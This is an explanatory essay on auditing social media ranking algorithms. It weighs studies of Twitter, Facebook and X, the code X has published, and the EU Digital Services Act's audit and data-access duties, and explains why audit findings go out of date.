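Even a perfect explanation of a ranking model would describe only how it responds to a given user and post. It wouldn't show what creators will make next month or how users' habits will change. Before the Chinese platform's sleep campaign, for example, engineers could have learned exactly why the model gave each celebrity video its score and still not known that telling people to go to bed would keep them up later. Some of the most serious surprises come from such reactions, so interpretability alone cannot predict a platform's behaviour.

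Engineers can still use interpretability together with experiments. A feedback loop has to act through the model each time the model retrains, and interpretability can show what changed there. Luo and colleagues suspected that the reminders had taught the system about users' interest in celebrities, but they had to infer this from indirect patterns. If engineers had found a unit that reliably responds to celebrity videos, they could have compared its activity in users who received the bonus and users who didn't. A rise only among users who received the bonus would have supported the explanation within days, and might have given the engineers reason to end the campaign early.

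Monitoring a model's units over time would require units that keep the same meaning as the model retrains, which the autoencoder studies haven't established. Pinterest has a similar difficulty with its simpler importance scores, and compares trends only within a single version of a model. Engineers would also have to know which units to watch, or check all of them and accept some false alarms.

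## What audits have found and what access they need

An engineer needs a copy of a ranking model to ablate its features or steer its units. Outsiders rarely have one, so auditors usually study what the system shows people, or change what it shows and measure how people react. What auditors can learn depends on their method and on how much access they have.

| Method | What it can establish | Main weakness |
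| --- | --- | --- |
| Automated test accounts | What the system recommends to an account with a known history | Bots don't choose posts or lose interest as people do |
| Donated user data | What real people saw | Volunteers may be unusual, and their data doesn't include the posts the system rejected |
| Browser tools that reorder feeds | How a particular change in the order affects people | They can only use posts that researchers can collect, and usually work only on computers |
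| Experiments run with the platform | How the platform's own changes affect large groups | The platform decides who can study what |
| Inspection of code and records | Whether a rule exists, and what staff knew or decided | Code doesn't show how people react |

Researchers can create as many test accounts as they like and control everything the accounts do, as in the earlier studies of YouTube and TikTok. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a common criticism is that researchers can't tell what an algorithm amplifies unless they control for users' behaviour. Hosseinmardi and colleagues controlled for it by comparing their bots with real users.

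Any claim that an algorithm "amplifies" something also needs a baseline. Most researchers use a reverse-chronological feed, which shows posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. This baseline is convenient but not neutral, because an account that posts 20 times a day gets 20 times as many places in the feed as one that posts once.

### Twitter's audit of political amplification

When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of its users on the chronological one. This group included nearly 2 million daily active accounts. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), a study by Twitter staff and academics, compared the group with a sample of users who had the ranked feed to find out which politicians the ranking helped.

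They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. Their measure was:

$$\text{amplification} = \frac{\text{share of ranked-feed users reached}}{\text{share of chronological-feed users reached}} - 1$$

If a party's tweets reach 6% of people with the ranked feed and 3% of people with the chronological one, the amplification is 100%.

The researchers applied this to 3,634 accounts of legislators in seven countries, using data from April to August 2020. In six countries, the ranking amplified the largest mainstream party of the right more than its counterpart on the left. In Canada, amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals. In Britain, it was 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for Labour. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant. Parties of the far left and far right generally got less amplification than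 moderate ones.

When the researchers measured each politician separately, however, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because a party's reach counts each user once, however many of its politicians that user sees. Here is an invented example with two parties of two politicians each, and 100 users on each type of feed:

| | Each politician's reach, chronological | Each politician's reach, ranked | Party's reach, chronological | Party's reach, ranked |
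| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Party A | 10 | 20 | 10 (same people) | 20 (same people) |
| Party B | 10 | 20 | 10 (same people) | 40 (different people) |

Every politician has an amplification of 100%, but Party A as a whole has 100% and Party B has 300%. An auditor could make the algorithm look neutral by reporting only the individual figures, or heavily biased by reporting only the party figures.

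Huszár and colleagues had a randomised experiment and access to Twitter's internal data, which let them measure the effect, but they didn't establish why the right gained more. They mention that parties use Twitter in different ways, leave the cause to later research, and say that a full causal model of the feed was well beyond the scope of their study. Because they didn't seriously try to explain the difference, their study doesn't show that nobody could have.

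The experiment also had two flaws. People on the chronological feed saw tweets that people on the ranked feed had shared, which probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also been using differences between the groups to improve its ranking, so the ranked feed changed over the years partly because of the experiment.

### What engagement ranking selects

Party totals don't show what kind of tweets the ranking favours. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) examined this without Twitter's help. In February 2023, 806 American users installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets in their ranked feed. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order.

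The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological tweets in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings normally vary. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | Ranked compared with chronological |
| --- | --- |
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
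| Reader's feelings about the other side after reading | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall, but they liked the political tweets in the ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. This is good evidence of a proxy failure, because Twitter's own tests had shown that the ranked feed increased the time people spent on the platform.

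The researchers also built a third feed from the tweets each participant most wanted to see. It was less angry and hostile, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Asking people what they want may produce a feed that is more pleasant but also more one-sided, although the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from.

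The participants were younger and more Democratic than American Twitter users in general, and the audit captured their feeds at only one moment. The algorithm also influenced the baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, and those accounts then appear in their chronological feed.

### Facebook's feed changed during the experiment

Researchers who work with a platform can run much larger experiments. During the 2020 American election, Meta let a group of academics study Facebook and Instagram. In one experiment, they moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*). These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political attitudes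 didn't measurably change.

*Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that Meta had altered the feed that the 2023 paper treated as ordinary. Around the election, Meta had introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's feed, which were meant to make news from untrustworthy sources less visible. The 2023 paper didn't report these changes.

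Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using a different Meta dataset, Bagchi and colleagues estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after election day, 3 November. If the emergency changes caused that fall, they affected 51 of the experiment's 91 days and reduced the share by roughly 13% on average over the whole experiment. In that case, without the changes, the share of untrustworthy content would have been about 32% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, rather than 41% lower.

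On those assumptions, the criticism weakens the finding but doesn't reverse it. However, the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently, and a surge of false claims about the election could have hidden part of the changes' effect. Nobody outside Meta can do the calculation properly, because the company hasn't published when most of the 63 changes took effect or what each one did.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had publicly announced changes to its algorithm but that the researchers hadn't discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News. The researchers had registered their plans in advance, which stops them from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms. Bagchi and colleagues warn that a company could improve its feed while it knows someone is studying it.

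UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), an article by the misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, describes another result from the same project, published in July 2026. Across 231 million American Facebook accounts, sources that fact-checkers had repeatedly caught posting falsehoods supplied 1.1% of what the median user saw. But 23% of users received nearly 80% of this content. In an experiment with almost 16,000 volunteers, removing these sources' posts for three months cut exposure by about 70% and changed none of the ten outcomes measured on each platform, including belief in false claims.

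This is strong evidence that removing a small amount of known misinformation for a few months has little effect on people's beliefs. It is weaker evidence about misinformation in general, because the treatment removed only about three of the 250 posts a Facebook user saw each day, from a feed that the emergency measures had already cleaned up, and it counted any source the fact-checkers had missed as trustworthy. Meta ended its American fact-checking programme in 2025, so nobody can repeat the experiment there in the same form.

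Wagner judged the project's research rigorous and trustworthy, but he argued that the project shouldn't be a model for later collaborations because it was "independence by permission", as he told Tech Policy Press in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta ran the measuring systems and could decide whether there would be another study.

### Experiments without the platform's permission

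*Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media* (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2025) reports that platforms rarely agree to such collaborations. One workaround is to change the feed inside the user's browser.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) reranked feeds in an experiment with 1,256 American users of X during the 2024 election campaign, described in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Whenever a participant opened the feed, a browser extension sent the posts to the researchers' server. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts with at least four. The server then returned the feed in a new order. This process added about three seconds to the feed's initial loading time.

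After three days without changes, the researchers ran two week-long experiments, each with its own control group. In one, they pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and people saw 91% fewer of them. In the other, they inserted extra flagged posts from other participants' feeds, because they couldn't search X's full collection of posts.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer flagged posts ended up 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The researchers equate each change to about three years of the rise in polarisation in the United States, which makes it sound larger than about two points on a 100-point scale. The confidence interval for the first result runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be close to zero. The two experiments found effects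 of similar size in opposite directions, which supports the finding.

Neither experiment significantly changed how often people liked or reposted things. A platform that made the change could still lose some engagement. Companies care about differences of 0.1%, and an experiment with 1,256 people is far too small to detect them.

This method shows how a different ranking would affect people, but not how X's own ranking does. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) studied X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, using a setting that anyone could change. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed beforehand, so the researchers could measure the effects of turning the algorithm on as well as off.

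| Outcome | Turning the algorithm on | Turning it off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 |
| Thinks the criminal investigations into Donald Trump are unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

The figures are percentage-point differences from people who stayed on their original feed. All the figures in the first column are statistically significant, and none in the second are.

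The asymmetry probably exists because the algorithm introduced people to conservative activists, whom they followed and kept following. Someone who then switches to the chronological feed still sees those activists' posts. If this is right, an experiment that only turns an algorithm off, as the one at Meta did, can find no effect even though the algorithm has changed people's views.

Gauthier and colleagues also recorded what each feed contained. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feed and 17.1% of the algorithmic one, while liberal posts made up 32% and 33%. X's algorithm "favours conservatives" in the sense that it increased their share of posts more, but liberal posts were still about twice as common in both feeds. Posts by news organisations showed a much larger change, falling from 26.7% of the chronological feed to 11.3% of the algorithmic one.

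The first column covers only about 1,200 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed before the experiment. They may differ from other users in ways the survey didn't measure. The effects also seem to come mostly from Republicans and independents. Turning the algorithm on didn't measurably change how people felt about the two parties, whereas Piccardi's reordering did. These results are compatible, because Piccardi's tool removed nearly all of one kind of hostile post and X's setting changes many things slightly.

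### What X published

None of these researchers needed X's code. X has nevertheless published more of it than any other large platform, in four main releases:

| Release | What became available | What was missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code, and the score weights | The trained models, the data, and most of the code for detecting rule violations |
| January 2026 | Code for the new Grok-based system | The score weights, the training data and the trained model |
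| May 2026 | More code, and a small trained model that outsiders can run | The score weights X was using |
| August 2026 | The weights, the filters, and 10 to 15 times as much code | The Grok-based systems that predict rule violations |

Readers of the 2023 code quickly found a label called "author_is_republican", but Fortune (2023) reported that the code didn't show how the company used it. A program might use such a label to promote Republicans, or only to count their posts and check that an update hadn't hurt them.

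The January 2026 release had no such labels. Gregor Wiedemann, a computational social scientist, thinks this made the system less transparent. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he argues that preferences that programmers once wrote into the code are now inside the trained model. If the model has learned that angry posts get replies, it can favour populists without anyone programming it to. That mechanism is plausible, and it fits what Milli and colleagues found on the older system. But the release can neither confirm nor rule out Wiedemann's claim that X's model favours the far right.

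Narayanan made a related point about the 2023 code in a piece for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He wrote that data matters much more than code, because two algorithms trained on the same data will generally behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. If engineers used X's published code to train a model on a cooking site's logs, the model would learn to recommend recipes. Someone who reads only the code therefore can't tell what X's model has learned from its users.

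Even an explicit rule can be hard to interpret. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' tweets by two to four, which doesn't necessarily mean two to four times as many readers. In the first worked example, three posts scored 0.29, 0.28 and 0.15. Doubling the last post's score moves it from third place to first, while doubling the first post's score leaves the order unchanged. Narayanan concludes that only Twitter could know the real effect on reach, and only if it had run an A/B test.

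### Does the published code match the live feed?

Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in August 2026 that anyone could now see the same ranking code X uses every day. ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026) also reports that X gave outside researchers early access, and that they trained and ran its scoring system, Phoenix.

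This shows that the code is complete enough to work, but not that X runs the same code with the same settings. Outsiders who train their own model also get different parameters from X's, and their model would give different forecasts even if they had X's data, as Google's retraining experiments showed.

Solomon Messing wrote for NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics that he saw nothing to suggest the published parts of the 2023 release weren't authentic. That is reassuring but far from proof, and nothing X has published so far would let an outsider confirm that the published code matches the system X runs.

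An auditor with access to X's servers could check it directly:

1. The auditor picks a few thousand real requests at random. X must not choose them, since it could pick ones that match.
2. For each request, X hands over the inputs, the model version and the order in which it showed the posts.
3. The auditor runs the published code with that version's parameters and compares the two orders.

If they differ, either the code is different or X has left out an input. This check would need strict privacy rules because the inputs include people's histories.

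Users can do a small part of this themselves. People in X's pilot of the page for checking visibility labels who posted at least ten times in the past month can download that month's labels as a file. If enough of them donated their files, researchers could compare the reach of labelled and unlabelled posts. Lower reach wouldn't necessarily be due to the label, since a post that X has labelled as spam might have reached few people anyway.

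Published code also goes out of date. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Musk promised a new release every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. The next major release came about 16 weeks later, in May, and the one after that came another 13 weeks later, in August. Business Standard reports that X plans further updates.

### What European law requires

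X can stop publishing its code whenever it likes. The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) instead gives regulators and researchers legal rights to information. Its strictest rules cover platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which include X, TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. For recommendation systems, these platforms have five main duties:

- They must explain in their terms, in plain language, the main parameters of each recommendation system and why some matter more than others.
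- They must offer at least one version of each system that doesn't use profiling, which means using personal data to predict someone's interests or behaviour.
- Every year, and before launching anything likely to have a critical effect, they must assess the risks their systems create for such things as elections, children, public health and fundamental rights. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce those risks.
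- They must pay for a yearly audit by an independent firm and publish its report, though they can remove confidential information.
- They must give approved researchers access to internal data for research on those risks, and give researchers access to data that is already public on the platform.

Regulators can also make a company explain how its recommendation system works and how the company tested it. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide yearly turnover.

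A company can meet the legal duty to explain the main parameters while revealing little. X could truthfully write that it ranks posts by the user's past activity and the predicted chance of likes, replies and reports. Narayanan would rightly call this useful, but a reader still couldn't predict what the feed would contain.

The risk assessment is more demanding because a company has to consider effects on people. But like an A/B test, it can miss slow harms and harms to small groups.

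In the yearly audits, the auditor gives a separate opinion on each of these duties, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. Companies published the first round in late 2024. An auditor can confirm that a non-profiling feed exists by opening the app and checking the code behind the option. To judge whether the company has properly reduced its risks, the auditor has to decide what counts as enough, because the law sets no numerical threshold. A positive opinion here means that the auditor found the company's process acceptable. Unlike Huszár's and Gauthier's studies, it doesn't measure how the ranking affects people.

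Enforcement on recommendation systems has been slow. The Commission opened a case against X in December 2023 and asked for internal documents about X's recommendation system in January 2025. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid checkmarks, its advertising archive and its failure to give researchers access to public data, but not over its recommendation system. In January 2026 it extended the remaining investigation to cover the risks of X's move to a Grok-based recommendation system.

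The Commission opened a case against TikTok in February 2024 and another that December, about election risks linked to TikTok's recommendations. In February 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalised recommendations. TikTok can respond before any final decision. By then, more than two years after the first case opened, the Commission had not issued a final decision about how either company ranks posts.

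The fine over researchers' access may matter more for audits than its size suggests. Bagchi and colleagues relied on a dataset of news links that Meta had not updated since 2022, and note that X and Reddit had also become less open. They think the DSA could make independent audits possible if the authorities enforce it properly.

### Objections to auditing

Companies often object that people will exploit whatever an audit reveals. X gave this reason for withholding the classifiers that predict rule violations. The concern is fair, since a spammer who could run a classifier could reword a message until it passed. Narayanan accepts the risk but doesn't think it justifies secrecy in general, because platforms can detect manipulation and make their ranking harder to manipulate. X could also show the classifiers to an auditor without publishing them, and the auditor could check, for example, whether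 they wrongly flag posts in a particular dialect. The public would have to trust the auditor, but that is better than having to trust X alone.

Privacy is a harder problem because the records that would best explain a feed show what people read late at night and whom they message. A trained model can reveal some of this too. Removing names doesn't help much when a list of followed accounts can identify a person. Auditors can work on the company's own computers and take away only totals, or they can ask people to donate their data, as Gauthier and colleagues did. In their study, the extension saved the posts to a file on the participant's own device, and participants decided whether to upload it. Relying on consent reduces the sample size. In the first survey, only 784 of the 6,043 people who completed it ran the extension.

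The trade-secret argument is stronger for withholding the details of a model's design than for withholding data on its effects, because a competitor gains little from learning that a feed shows 58% fewer posts from news organisations. Under the DSA, a platform can ask to change a data request that would expose trade secrets, but it must propose another way to provide the data or an equally suitable substitute. X has published its weights and ranking code, and the public evidence doesn't show whether doing so has harmed the company.

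Some critics worry that audits will become paperwork. A company that pays its auditor can hire a more agreeable one next year, and a checklist of duties rewards companies for writing documents. It would help to require auditors to report a few measured results, such as how the ranked feed differs from the chronological one for a random sample of users, with the method fixed in advance. Companies would soon learn to do well on those measures, as they do on any proxy, so the auditor would need to add new ones each year.

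Munger goes further in *What did we learn about political communication from the Meta2020 partnership?*, arguing that governments can't regulate platforms by waiting for academic studies, because the platforms change too quickly for anyone to repeat the work. He would require the companies to measure and disclose their own effects. They have the data and already run thousands of experiments, so this seems the only way to keep up. But the baseline changed during the experiment that Meta's staff and partners ran in 2020, and someone outside the company would still have to look for problems like that.

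### Why an audit expires

Audits of recommendation systems can go out of date as the systems and their users change. Huszár and colleagues studied Twitter's 2020 feed. Since then, the company has changed owners and replaced the ranking system, and its users have changed too. Gauthier's experiment was published in 2026 but took place in 2023, before X moved to its Grok-based transformer. Neither study can establish which party the current feed favours.

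A model can also change without any redesign. Some platforms now send new parameters to their live models every minute or so, and two models with equal accuracy can treat unusual cases very differently. Suppose an auditor finds that posts in Welsh get 95% as many views as equally well-liked posts in English, and decides that's close enough. If the company trained the model five times on the same data, the figure might range from 80% to 105%. The auditor has measured only one version, and next week's could give a different figure within that range.

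Gauthier and colleagues warn that a platform can change its algorithm during a study without the researchers knowing. The measured effect is then an average over several versions of the algorithm, one of which may have caused most of it.

Audit findings about code tend to last longer than findings about what a model has learned. If an auditor confirms that a filter removes every post from blocked accounts, that stays true until someone edits the filter or the code around it, and a record of code changes would show when to check again. What a model has learned can shift with each retraining, so an auditor has to test it again each time. Companies could automate much of this testing by running a fixed set of requests through every new version and comparing the results with the normal variation between copies. In the Welsh example, a fall from 95% to 85% would be within that variation, but a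 fall to 60% would justify an investigation before launch.

For this to work, the company has to keep old versions of the model and a dated list of major changes, and let the auditor see both. Storing every update may be impractical when the model changes each minute, but a daily copy would be enough for most questions. These automatic tests would still cover only the model. To find out whether a feed is changing people's opinions, researchers would have to recruit people and wait weeks, as Gauthier's team did, and the platform would be running a different model by the time they had an answer.
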